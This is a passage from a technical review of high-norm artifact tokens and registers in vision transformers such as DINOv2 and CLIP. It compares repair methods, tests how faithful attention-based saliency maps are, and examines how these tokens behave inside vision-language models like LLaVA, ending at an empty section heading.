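Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of A_iC over the patches. If one patch out of 256 attends to [CLS] with a weight of 0.40 and the others with 0.01, the penalty is about 251. If half the patches attend to it with a weight of 0.40, the penalty is zero. The term therefore penalizes heavy attention to [CLS] when it comes from a few patches, but not when it comes from many. For DINOv2, a second loss term kept the [CLS] output close to the original. For OpenCLIP, the second term was the usual loss for matching images with captions.

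Ma and colleagues tested OpenCLIP-L on zero-shot segmentation, which labels each patch by comparing its vector with the text vectors of the class names. On VOC 2012, the unmodified model scored 33.4 mIoU. A test-time register raised this to 35.1, masking to 40.5, surgery to 43.0 and fine-tuning to 45.1. The fine-tuned model had almost 20,000 extra training steps on image–text pairs. Some of its gain may come from that training itself, because the comparison includes no model with the same extra training but no penalty.

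Blocking the readout in OpenCLIP-L with a mask lowered the norms of its outliers by only 18% but improved segmentation by seven points. Moving the high-norm activity into a register improved segmentation by less than two points. Most of the gain from masking must therefore come from changes in patches with ordinary norms.

### Patches that drift without growing

The training of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, provides further evidence of a problem in ordinary patches. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that in its largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters and four registers, patch norms stayed stable throughout training, as they should with registers, and ImageNet accuracy kept rising. But segmentation performance on VOC began to decline after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level. Over the same period, patch tokens became more similar to the [CLS] token, and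 each patch came to resemble a growing number of unrelated patches in the image.

To counter this, the team introduced Gram anchoring, which ties the similarities between patches to those in an earlier, better version of the model. Let X_S hold the student's patch vectors, one per row and each scaled to length 1, and let X_G hold the earlier model's. The loss is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

which adds up the squared differences between all pairs of cosine similarities. If an image had only two patches, with a similarity of 0.8 in the student and 0.2 in the earlier model, the loss would be 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The vectors themselves can change freely as long as the similarities between them stay the same, so the model can continue to learn better features. The team applied the loss only after a million steps, and it still repaired badly degraded patches.

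Other groups have since tried the method. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tumours, used it for the final 20,000 training steps, with a checkpoint from step 200,000 as the anchor. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect depends on model size and the choice of anchor. With a DINO model as the anchor, a Base-sized encoder became much better at matching the same part of an object across different views, but its patches recorded colour and texture only slightly better. A Large encoder showed nearly the opposite pattern, so keeping the similarities within one image does not guarantee either ability.

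Marouani and colleagues instead changed the architecture, giving [CLS] and patches separate normalisation weights and, in the first third of the layers, separate query, key and value matrices. Average segmentation rose from 64.5 mIoU in the standard design to 66.6. With separate matrices but shared normalisation, it reached only 64.7. The full model has 8% more parameters but performs the same number of operations, because each token still passes through only one set of weights.

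This change also helps models that already have registers, raising the ADE20K score of a DINOv2-L with four registers from 45.6 to 47.5 mIoU. It did not help a Large DeiT-III model, whose segmentation score peaked midway through training and then dropped sharply. That model had a learned attention bias to prevent high-norm tokens, so this is a second case of patches losing local detail without developing high norms. Marouani and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of any training task for individual patches.

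LaSt-ViT, by Shi and colleagues, changes how the model builds its summary during training. Let x[i, j] be coordinate j of patch i's output. The method smooths each patch's vector along its coordinates to get x̂[i, j], and then computes a stability score:

S[i, j] = x̂[i, j] / (|x̂[i, j] − x[i, j]| + ε)

For each coordinate, the summary is the average of x[i, j] over the K patches with the highest scores. Shi and colleagues expect patches on the subject to change less under smoothing, so the summary should come mainly from those patches.

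In zero-shot segmentation on VOC, CLIP-B rose from 49.0 to 75.0 mIoU and CLIP-L from 17.1 to 72.4. With DINO, keeping the patches that most resembled the summary found objects slightly better than LOST did, with a CorLoc of 64.4 against 61.9.

The stability score may not be the main reason LaSt-ViT improves segmentation. Shi and colleagues also trained an OpenCLIP-B model that used the highest value of each coordinate over all patches as its summary. It scored 71.9 on the VOC segmentation test, compared with 10.7 for the standard summary and 75.9 for the best version of LaSt-ViT. Patches with negative smoothed values cannot score well in the formula, so LaSt-ViT partly works like taking the maximum. The stability score does have other benefits. Taking the maximum lowered ImageNet accuracy from 55.8% to 53.1%, while LaSt-ViT raised it to 56.2%. LaSt-ViT also did better than the maximum on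 COCO, another segmentation test.

### How the repairs compare

The table gives scores for DINOv2, mostly the Large model, on segmentation and with two object-finding methods. Each cell gives the score without the repair, then with it.

| Repair | Tested by | ADE20K (mIoU) | VOC 2007, LOST (CorLoc) | VOC 2007, TokenCut (CorLoc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained registers | Darcet and colleagues | 46.6 / 47.9 | 35.3 / 55.4 | – |
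| Trained registers | Marouani and colleagues | 45.7 / 45.6 | – | – |
| Trained registers | Jiang and colleagues | 48.2 / 49.1 | 32.2 / 56.2 | – |
| Trained registers | Ma and colleagues | – | – | 60.1 / 65.6 |
| Test-time register | Jiang and colleagues | 48.2 / 49.1 | 32.2 / 53.8 | – |
| Test-time register | Ma and colleagues | – | – | 60.1 / 64.6 |
| Self-distilled registers | Chen and colleagues | 47.8 / 48.7 | – | – |
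| Separate processing, added to registers | Marouani and colleagues | 45.6 / 47.5 | – | – |
| Masking | Ma and colleagues | – | – | 60.1 / 61.7 |
| Value surgery | Ma and colleagues | – | – | 60.1 / 66.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Ma and colleagues | – | – | 60.1 / 65.7 |

Scores from different teams are not directly comparable. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on DINOv2's keys, while Jiang and colleagues reported the best result from the keys, queries and values of the last four layers. Ma and colleagues tried 26 settings of TokenCut for each method and dataset and kept the best. The models differ too, because some teams used Meta's public weights and others trained their own on less data. On ADE20K, scores for the unmodified DINOv2 models differ by up to 2.5 points, more than any repair in the table gained.

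The choice of object-finding method matters even more. Trained registers raise DINOv2-L's score by 24 points with LOST but only 5.5 with TokenCut, which already scores 60.1 without any repair. TokenCut divides all the patches into two groups at once, so a few odd tokens are less likely to ruin the result. Part of the well-known 20-point gain from registers is therefore due to how sensitive LOST is to these tokens.

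On DINOv2-L, the TokenCut scores for trained registers, surgery and fine-tuning are within a point of each other, too close to rank, and masking is clearly weaker. Masking did much better on DINOv2-g, where readout seems almost essential for high norms. It raised CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 52.4 to 62.1, about as much as a test-time register did. On the COCO photographs, masking beat every other repair, scoring 55.6 against 52.3 for trained registers.

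### Is it enough to move the storage?

Shi and colleagues argue that registers don't fix the underlying problem. Registers remove the high norms, but the patches that most resemble the summary still tend to lie in the background, and the network still stores global information, but in a different place.

The reply is that dense tasks use only the patch tokens, so whatever a discarded register contains can't harm them. The best evidence is that test-time registers, which move the high-norm activity without changing any weights, achieve nearly all of the gain that trained registers do with LOST.

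Both sides are right, but about different tasks. LOST and TokenCut compare patches with each other, and a linear layer for segmentation can learn to ignore content that all patches share. For these uses, it matters little that a patch of sky also resembles the summary. The original DINO has a strong background bias by Shi and colleagues' measure, yet it is still among the best models for finding objects. Zero-shot segmentation, however, compares each patch with a text vector that training has matched to the summary, so a patch of sky that resembles the summary of a dog photograph gets the label "dog". Moving a few long tokens does little to prevent this, which is why test-time registers helped OpenCLIP-L only a little, while LaSt-ViT helped CLIP a lot.

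DINOv3's registers controlled the norms, but long training still eroded the similarities between patches, which even LOST and TokenCut depend on. At that scale, a model seems to need both registers and some direct way to preserve those similarities.

### Which encoders have registers

Meta distributes DINOv2 both with and without four registers, so a result for "DINOv2" may apply to only one of the two versions. DINOv3 comes with four. *ViT-5* (2026), an update of the standard vision transformer, also includes four at every size, from 22 million to 449 million parameters. The paper attributes the model's cleaner attention maps to the combination of registers and a different position embedding, so registers alone may not produce the same improvement.

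Developers of CLIP-style encoders have been slower to add registers. Jiang and colleagues found no public OpenCLIP model with registers in 2025, so they could compare trained and test-time registers only on DINOv2. The standard OpenCLIP weights still produce high-norm tokens among the image patches unless the user adds a repair.

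## Can a saliency map still be trusted?

A saliency map is any heat map meant to show which regions of an image a model's output depended on. Reading an attention map this way relies on the patch integration assumption, that the model's summary of the image is an attention-weighted average of local patch features. High-norm tokens break this assumption because their features are no longer local. Registers can also break it, if much of the summary comes from them instead of the patches.

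### Evidence from the dog, attention on the sky

We can return to the three-patch photograph of a dog and give each token a number for how much evidence for "dog" it holds. The head starts with 4, the flank with 2, and the sky and [CLS] with 0 each. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that tokens pass on their content unchanged and that the network has only attention and residual connections.

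1. In a middle layer, the sky token gives 0.6 of its attention to the head, 0.3 to the flank and 0.1 to itself. It takes in 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3. The other tokens attend only to themselves, so the residual connection doubles the head to 8 and the flank to 4.
2. In the last layer, [CLS] gives 0.8 of its attention to the sky and 0.1 to each dog patch. It receives 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.6.

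The attention map puts 80% of the weight on the sky, but all the evidence came from the dog's pixels. The head supplied 2.72 (0.8 directly and 1.92 through the sky token) and the flank supplied 0.88. The map correctly shows which token [CLS] drew on, but it highlights a part of the picture that supplied no evidence.

### What each kind of map measures

Other saliency methods produce different maps for the same network. The table shows the percentage of total saliency that each method assigns to each patch.

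| Method | Dog's head | Dog's flank | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 10.0 | 10.0 | 80.0 |
| Attention rollout | 34.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 58.7 | 16.7 | 24.6 |
| Input gradient | 34.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| Input × gradient | 75.6 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Occlusion | 75.6 | 24.4 | 0.0 |

**Attention rollout**, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows attention back through all the layers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the rule as

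R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}

where A_L is the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix I stands for the residual connection. Rollout does not assume that a token still describes its own patch, so it returns some of the sky's weight to the dog. But it assumes that attention weights measure how much information moves, and that the old content of a token always counts for half. It also ignores what the tokens contain, so the sky keeps credit for its own content, which included no evidence of a dog. And because it uses no class score, the map is the same whichever class the user asks about, as *Protego* (2025) points out.

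Grad-CAM, which was developed for convolutional networks, weights each coordinate of the patch features by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all patches. It then adds up the weighted coordinates at each position. This assumes that each token still describes its own patch. If a token for a patch of sky holds information copied from a dog elsewhere in the image, Grad-CAM scores that patch as if it showed the dog.

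**Gradient-weighted relevance** is the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021). It resembles rollout, but each layer contributes the matrix

Â = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A holds the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, R holds relevance scores that the method carries back from the output, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. An attention weight now counts only if it affects the chosen class's score. The figures in the table use the attention weights for R, as a later, simpler version of the method does. The sky still gets 24.6%, all of it from the term I, which gives every token credit for keeping its own content.

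**Input gradients** measure how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. They follow the network's actual computation back to the pixels, so it doesn't matter which token carried the information. However, they measure sensitivity, not contribution. In the example, the sky contains no dog evidence but has the largest gradient, because even a trace of dog evidence there would raise the output steeply. In a network this simple, rollout is the same as the gradient apart from its scale. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the true contributions.

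In a nonlinear network, even that can fail. If a score rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, although the score would be lower without x. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image x′ to the real one:

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

The flat score has a gradient of 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

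**Occlusion** covers part of the image and measures how far the score falls. It is the most direct test of the pixels, and covering the sky in the example doesn't change the score. The network may still need the sky token, because it can use another blank patch for storage when one is covered. Lu and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP, where a new attention sink replaced each one they blocked.

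### What the last layer adds together

Lappe and Giese tested the assumption in real models by splitting the sum that forms the [CLS] token in the last attention layer. In a model with registers, the sum is

new [CLS] = Σ aᵢvᵢ (patches) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (registers) + a_C v_C + old [CLS]

where a stands for an attention weight and v for a value vector, and a_C v_C is what [CLS] takes from itself. The last term is the skip contribution, which the residual connection carries over from the layer before. An attention map shows the weights in the first term only.

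The register contribution was measured on photographs from the COCO dataset in the four public DINOv2 models with registers. The last-layer [CLS] token attended mainly to patches in the Small and Base models and more to registers in the Large and giant ones. In the giant model, the split between patches and registers varied greatly from image to image, and for some images [CLS] gave the patches almost no attention.

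To compare the full [CLS] output with versions built from patches alone or registers alone, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). If each row of X is the full output for one image and each row of Y is the partial output, both with their averages subtracted, then

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

XXᵀ is a table of dot products between all pairs of images, and CKA is the cosine similarity between two such tables. CKA is 1 when both outputs arrange the images in the same pattern. It is 0 if, for example, X separates four photographs into dogs and cats while Y separates them into indoors and outdoors, with one dog and one cat in each setting.

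Patches alone nearly reproduced the full output in the Small and Base models (a CKA close to 1), while in the giant model registers alone came closer than patches alone. A second test used a classifier trained on the full outputs for one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and applied it to the partial outputs. The classifier did poorly on patch-only outputs from the two larger models. This result is harder to interpret, because a classifier trained on one kind of vector can fail on another that contains the same information in a different form.

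For one photograph, the giant model with registers had a clean attention map, but the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the layer's whole attention output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost at right angles. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this large for every image. A large constant could also produce a similarity near zero, even when the patches supply all the information that differs between images. For example, if the patches contribute (3, 0, 0) for one image and the registers add (0, 0, 100) for every image, the cosine similarity for that image is only 0.03. CKA subtracts the average first, so this problem affects it much less.

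Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch and skip contributions in the DINOv2 models without registers. The three smaller models used both, while the skip contribution dominated in the giant model. The giant model's [CLS] token also approached its final value gradually, whereas in the other three it changed sharply in the last layer. Because the giant model's [CLS] token was nearly final by the last layer, that layer's attention map shows only a small correction. Removing registers would therefore not make that map a good explanation.

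It is less certain that registers supply facts about the image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, changed the registers after every layer in Small and Base models. The table shows the results for the Small DINOv3 model.

| Change to the registers | ImageNet subset (%) | VOC segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
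| None | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Set to zero | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Replaced with their averages | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Swapped between images | 62.0 | 78.6 |

The network needs plausible values in the registers, but they don't have to come from the image being processed. The test can detect dependence, since replacing [CLS] with its average reduced classification accuracy to chance. Sun and colleagues had already found that even the largest DINOv2 keeps its ImageNet accuracy when its registers are replaced with their averages.

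Lappe and Giese's patch-only output removes the register contribution, which is closer to setting it to zero than to swapping it. A fairer test would leave the attention weights on the registers unchanged but take the registers' values from another image. If CKA then rose close to 1 in the giant model, the patches would matter more than the published result suggests.

The Small and Base models pass the test, but it checks only whether the summary comes from patch tokens in the last layer. A sky token that had copied information about the dog would also pass, because it is a patch token. Last-layer attention is more reasonable in these models because their CKA is near 1 and the small versions of DINOv2 have no high-norm tokens.

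### Reading a class from every patch

Another popular saliency method applies the model's classifier to each patch token as if it were [CLS] and colours the patch by its score for the predicted class. No method relies more heavily on each token describing its own patch. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested this method on dozens of models, including DINOv2 with and without registers, and counted the images in which the average score was higher on the object than on the background.

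| DINOv2 size | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| Base | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Large | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| Giant | 75.6 | 96.8 |

Registers greatly improve the maps of the giant model but make those of the Large model worse. In CLIP and similar models, the maps are nearly always inverted, meaning that they score the background higher than the object. Only 4.3% of maps were not inverted for CLIP-L/14, and at most 22.5% for any model of this type. Some classifiers trained on labels also had inverted maps despite good accuracy, and Schaffer and colleagues found that the inversion was unrelated to registers.

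They also proved that a model's outputs do not determine what these maps look like. In a one-layer attention network, they found a family of weights that all give exactly the same optimal class scores, though their maps can score the object higher, the background higher or both the same. A simplified version with three patches shows how this can happen. Suppose the object patch starts with 5 units of evidence, two background patches start with 1 each, and [CLS] starts with zero. Attention adds α times the total of 7 to every token, and the classifier divides the result by α. The [CLS] score is then 7 for any nonzero α, but the object patch scores 7 + 5/α and each background patch scores 7 + 1/α. With α = 1, the object patch scores 12 and each background patch 8, while with α = −1 the scores are 2 and 6.

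The proof covers a toy network that decodes patch tokens after they can no longer affect the output, so it does not explain why CLIP's maps are inverted. It does show that a model can be accurate without having sensible patch scores.

### Attention maps scored as outlines

Three groups have treated last-layer attention maps as segmentations to measure how registers affect them. They average the [CLS] attention over all heads, turn the resulting map into a mask and compare the mask with human-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Ma and colleagues mark every patch above the map's average as object, as do Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*. The table gives the mIoU scores.

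| Tested by | Model | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2-L | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | DINOv2-L | 55.2 | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| Nozawa and colleagues | DINOv2-L | 52.4 | 53.7 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | DINOv2-g | 47.4 | 61.4 | 50.5 |
| Nozawa and colleagues | ViT-L, trained on ImageNet only | 51.9 | 63.7 | – |

Trained registers lowered the score of DINOv2-L in two of the three tests and raised it slightly in the third. The effect also depends on the metric. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, mIoU fell by 4.4 points while the percentage of correct pixels rose from 87.6 to 91.4. In the test by Nozawa and colleagues, mIoU rose and the percentage of correct pixels fell. Scores for the unmodified DINOv2-L range from 38.3 to 55.2, so image size and the exact scoring rule probably affect the score more than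 the registers do.

The poor results for DINOv2-L may come from one set of weights. Meta trained the version with registers separately, and Large was the only one of the four sizes that did worse with registers in the test by Schaffer and colleagues. When Nozawa and colleagues trained their own Large models on ImageNet, registers raised the score by almost 12 points.

### Why overlap with the object is the wrong test

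Thresholding a saliency map at its mean produces a mask that shows how attention is distributed over the patches, but not how much they receive in total. Patches that together receive 1% of the [CLS] attention can produce the same mask as patches that receive 99%. Registers can therefore improve the mask while taking over the patches' role in producing the output, which the mask is meant to explain. DINOv2-g gained 14 points from trained registers, and Lappe and Giese found the weakest link between patches and output in the giant model with registers.

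The cutoff also explains part of the benefit of removing artifacts. If one sky patch receives 80% of the attention across 256 patches, the other 255 average only a fifth of the cutoff, and most of the dog disappears from the mask. Moving that attention elsewhere brings the dog back, whether or not the output depended on the sky patch. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes a similar case in models that process images with text, where removing an attention sink changed the map but left the answers nearly the same.

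Overlap scores measure how well a map finds the object, but a model does not always use the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and would score badly. A map can also find the object without using the model at all. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed blob in the centre of the frame as a map for images with large, centred objects. The blob reached the top of the scale in the Pointing Game, which checks whether the brightest pixel lies on the object, and had higher average precision than most real methods.

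They also found a less obvious failure in layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output score among the pixels. The pixel scores should add up to the output score, but in several hierarchical transformers the usual rules let the total fall to zero or grow several times too large. The maps still located objects well because that depends on where the scores are highest, not on their total.

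Overlap is unreliable even as a measure of local features. Nozawa and colleagues trained Base and Large models with registers, and the Base model's attention maps scored 68.3 mIoU, compared with 63.7 for the Large model's. But when they trained a linear layer to label ADE20K scenes from patch tokens, the Large model scored much higher, with 43.2 compared with the Base model's 30.8.

### Testing what the output depends on

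Faithfulness is how closely a map matches what the model's output depends on. The usual test removes patches in the map's order of importance. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out all 196 patches of an image one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and plots the model's performance. The faithfulness score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, relevance propagation 0.340 and the paper's own gradient-based method 0.382. On a two-class VOC test, rollout fell to 0.148 while relevance propagation rose to 0.403, perhaps because rollout cannot distinguish between classes.

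*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) first removes the areas a map marks as most important and measures how much of the model's score remains, so lower is better. On a very small vision transformer, rollout, which follows attention through all the layers, scored 0.211, compared with 0.367 for last-layer attention. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, slightly worse than the 0.480 from removing areas in random order. On MVTec, a dataset of manufactured objects with defects, rollout again beat last-layer attention, but RISE, a form of occlusion that uses many random masks, beat both, so the best method on one dataset may not be the best on another.

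Removal tests have problems too. A blanked-out patch is an unusual input, and the model may react to the blank square as well as to the missing content. Such replacements can be badly misleading, as the results for zeroed registers show. Masking experiments by Shi and colleagues also showed that vision transformers can tolerate losing much of an image. Nishankar and colleagues report in *HiLRP* that one common measure, faithfulness correlation, was no better than noise across the models they tested, because covering an important region often left the prediction unchanged.

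Redundancy causes part of this. If a model needs to see only one of a dog's eyes, covering either eye alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Shapley values avoid the problem by averaging a region's effect over many combinations of other visible and hidden regions, which gives each eye half the credit. Exact values require too many combinations, so *HiLRP* samples combinations of larger image segments and checks whether other methods agree.

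These comparisons don't settle how registers affect faithfulness. *Does Explainability Transfer?* evaluates 13 methods on eight networks, but no two of the networks differ only in their registers. One could test whether cleaner maps are also more faithful by running occlusion, integrated gradients, rollout and last-layer attention on matched models with and without registers, using the same removal test throughout.

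### Should models drop registers and early [CLS] tokens?

Lappe and Giese propose building future models without registers or a [CLS] token in the hidden layers. The image summary would then have to come from the final patch tokens. They recognise that the network might go back to storing global information in patches, and suggest preventing this with a direct constraint on the patch tokens, such as the one in *SINDER*.

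Under the proposal, last-layer attention would accurately show how the final tokens form the summary. Those tokens might still not describe their own patches, because patches can exchange information in every earlier layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues found long tokens in Swin and PVT, which have no [CLS] token, and Shi and colleagues found a background bias even in a model that averages its patch outputs.

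It is also unknown whether forcing the summary to come from patches lowers accuracy. Lappe and Giese call for a comparison between models of similar complexity to find out. An older classifier called CaiT already processes [CLS] separately from the patches, but according to Ma and colleagues, its designers never studied how this affects high-norm tokens. Measuring those tokens in CaiT would be an easy first step. Until someone shows a clear benefit, it seems better to keep registers where they improve the patch features and to stop treating last-layer attention as an explanation in large models.

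### Checks before relying on a map

Last-layer attention is a reasonable first look at a Small or Base DINOv2 model. For larger models, and for CLIP, it is safer to start with a method that tests the pixels, such as occlusion or integrated gradients. Several checks can then show whether a particular map deserves any trust:

1. Before drawing an attention map, add up the attention that [CLS] gives to patches, to registers and to itself. Plotting software often rescales the brightest patch to full brightness, which hides a tiny total.
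2. Measure token norms at several layers and mark the high-norm positions on the map. A bright spot at one of these positions says little about the pixels underneath.
3. Compute the [CLS] output from patches alone for a few hundred images and compare it with the full output by CKA. One image or one cosine similarity is not enough.
4. Remove pixels in the order the map gives, and compare the result with a random order and with a blob in the centre of the frame. Repeat the test with a different fill, such as a blur or the image's average colour.
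5. To find out whether a token matters, replace its vector in a middle layer with one from another image. Covering its patch tests only the pixels, and setting the vector to zero can disrupt the whole network.
6. Add a test-time register. If the map changes a lot and the output barely changes, the original bright spots were not a guide to the evidence. The same kind of edit lets anyone who controls the model move the spots on purpose.
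7. Replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If it looks much the same, it reflects the image or the design of the network and not what the model learned.

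## What happens to these tokens inside a vision-language model?

A vision-language model passes the output tokens of a vision encoder to a language model, along with a question about the image. Many open models use CLIP as the encoder, and CLIP has high-norm tokens. Some of the language model's inputs therefore come from patches of sky or wall but hold information about the whole picture. Researchers disagree about how much attention the language model gives these tokens, but in most tests its answers stay about the same when the tokens are removed.

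### From the encoder to the language model

LLaVA-1.5 is the simplest and most studied example. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, describe how it processes an image:

1. It pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 pixels on each side. CLIP ViT-L/14 turns this into 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens.
2. A connector, which is a two-layer MLP, converts each patch token separately into a vector of the size that the language model uses.
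3. The language model receives the 576 converted tokens row by row, followed by the question. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the words of the question can draw on the image but not the other way round.

This process does not mark which tokens are high-norm. If the sixth patch in the second row of a dog photograph shows blank sky, but its token holds a summary of the whole image, the language model receives that summary as token 30, in the position for that patch of sky. LLaVA does not pass the [CLS] token to the language model, so high-norm patch tokens may be the closest thing to an image summary that the model receives.

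InternVL-3.5 merges each block of 2 × 2 tokens into one before the connector, which mixes a high-norm token with its neighbours. It also cuts large images into tiles and encodes each tile separately, so every tile could have its own high-norm tokens.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that one connector cannot convert both high-norm tokens and other tokens well. They trained a separate connector for each kind. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, this raised accuracy from 57.8% to 60.6% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 68.5% to 70.8% in one with 3 billion. The gains were much smaller in LLaVA-7B, whose average over four benchmarks rose by at most 0.2 points even with an extra step that chose which tokens to use for each question.

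### Image tokens that resemble the start token

Language models have attention sinks of their own, usually the special token that marks the start of the text. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some image tokens behave in the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, words such as "knife" and "cup" attended to the right objects but also to a few irrelevant patches, which were the same for every word. The vectors of these patches had huge values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same two that are huge in the start token. Kang and colleagues called them visual attention sinks and identified them with the score

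φ(x) = max(|x[1415]|, |x[2533]|) / RMS(x)

where RMS is the root mean square of all the entries in the token's vector x. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. The vectors have 4,096 entries, so this means that a single coordinate accounts for at least 20²/4096, or about 10%, of the squared length. An average coordinate accounts for 0.02%.

Most visual sinks were in the background. Blocking the text from attending to them had little effect on performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. Kang and colleagues concluded that the attention on sinks was spare and could go to the rest of the image instead. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, works on one attention head at a time:

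- It skips heads that give less than 0.2 of their attention to the image. Among the rest, it selects those in which non-sink tokens receive a large enough share of the image attention, at least 0.8 for general questions.
- In the selected heads, it takes 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks such as the start token. Call this total Ω.
- It divides Ω among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have, so αⱼ becomes αⱼ + Ωαⱼ / Σαₖ, where the sum runs over those tokens.

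Suppose that, in one head, a word's attention is 0.45 on the start token, 0.05 on a visual sink, 0.30 on a dog, 0.10 on a wall and 0.10 on other words. The head qualifies because 0.40 of the 0.45 on the image is on non-sink tokens. The start token and visual sink together hold 0.50, so Ω is 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30. Dividing Ω between the dog and the wall in proportion to their existing attention raises the dog to 0.525 and the wall to 0.175.

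Scores rose on every reported benchmark in all six models tested. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy went from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs, and from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz, which consists of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. The researchers had to choose which heads to change, because when they redistributed attention in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero.

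These gains mainly show that some heads work better with more attention on the image, not that attention on visual sinks was wasted. In the example, nine-tenths of the redistributed attention came from the start token. The selection rule favours this because, for general questions, it selects only heads in which visual sinks hold at most a fifth of the image attention.

### Does the language model attend to the encoder's high-norm tokens?

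Kang and colleagues found their sinks by looking inside the language model, while Luo and colleagues started from token norms in the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, three to five patch tokens per image had norms above 100, while most were below 60. Across 1,000 image-question pairs, each high-norm token received on average 1.13% of the attention from the generated words, compared with 1.27% for each sink that formed in the language model and 0.15% for each other image token. In three other models, high-norm tokens received between 3 and 30 times as much attention as ordinary ones.

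The two kinds of sink also had huge values in different coordinates. For the encoder's high-norm tokens, these coordinates were 982, 2494 and 3263 instead of 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues' test would therefore tend to miss the encoder's tokens, so their method would treat these tokens as ordinary image content and give them more attention.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They report that the language model "largely disregards" the encoder's high-norm tokens and makes sinks out of other image tokens, which become almost parallel to the start token after the MLP in the language model's second layer. When they averaged the high-norm tokens in each of 1,000 images, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. Removing the high-norm tokens from the input changed the average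 benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8, and the score stayed at 52.8 when they also removed the language model's own sinks.

The two teams selected their tokens differently. Fan and colleagues chose tokens with a norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer, although LLaVA takes its image tokens from the layer before it. Luo and colleagues found that high-norm tokens stand out less in the last layer. The two sets probably overlap heavily, because the residual connection carries most of a vector from one layer to the next, but neither paper compares them.

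As in DINOv2, the high-norm tokens carry information about the image even though they are very similar from one image to another. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's tokens to classify the object in a photograph into one of ten classes. Accuracy was 86.5% using the average of an image's high-norm tokens and 51.2% using the average of five other tokens chosen at random. The figures for the brightness of the scene were 65.3% and 36.1%. Accuracy for the object's quadrant was close to the 25% expected from guessing in both cases.

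The language model can also extract some of this information. Luo and colleagues asked LLaVA 600 questions, giving it either only the high-norm tokens or only the others. GPT-4o had rated how much each question depended on the whole image. With only the high-norm tokens, LLaVA did well on questions about a simple image as a whole. For questions about details of complex images, it did better with only the other tokens.

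This is compatible with the pruning results. A handful of tokens can be enough to answer a broad question and still be unnecessary, because the other 570 or so contain the same facts. The benchmarks that Fan and colleagues used also include many questions that depend on local detail, such as those about objects, text and locations.

The disagreement about attention is harder to resolve. It may arise partly from whether attention is measured per token or in total, since four tokens with 1.13% each receive only 4.5% together. The language model could attend strongly to each one and still depend little on the group. But 1.13% is more than seven times what an ordinary token receives, which does not fit the description "largely disregards". Plotting the attention to both sets of tokens, layer by layer on the same images, would settle the disagreement.

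One of Luo and colleagues' own measurements suggests that a high norm in the encoder is not enough to produce a sink in the language model. They followed these tokens through the training of a smaller model whose encoder stayed frozen. No coordinate stood out while only the connectors were training. Soon after the language model began training too, one coordinate reached 44.0, and the next highest was 18.2. The language model seems to learn to treat these tokens differently.

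### What happens when the tokens are gone

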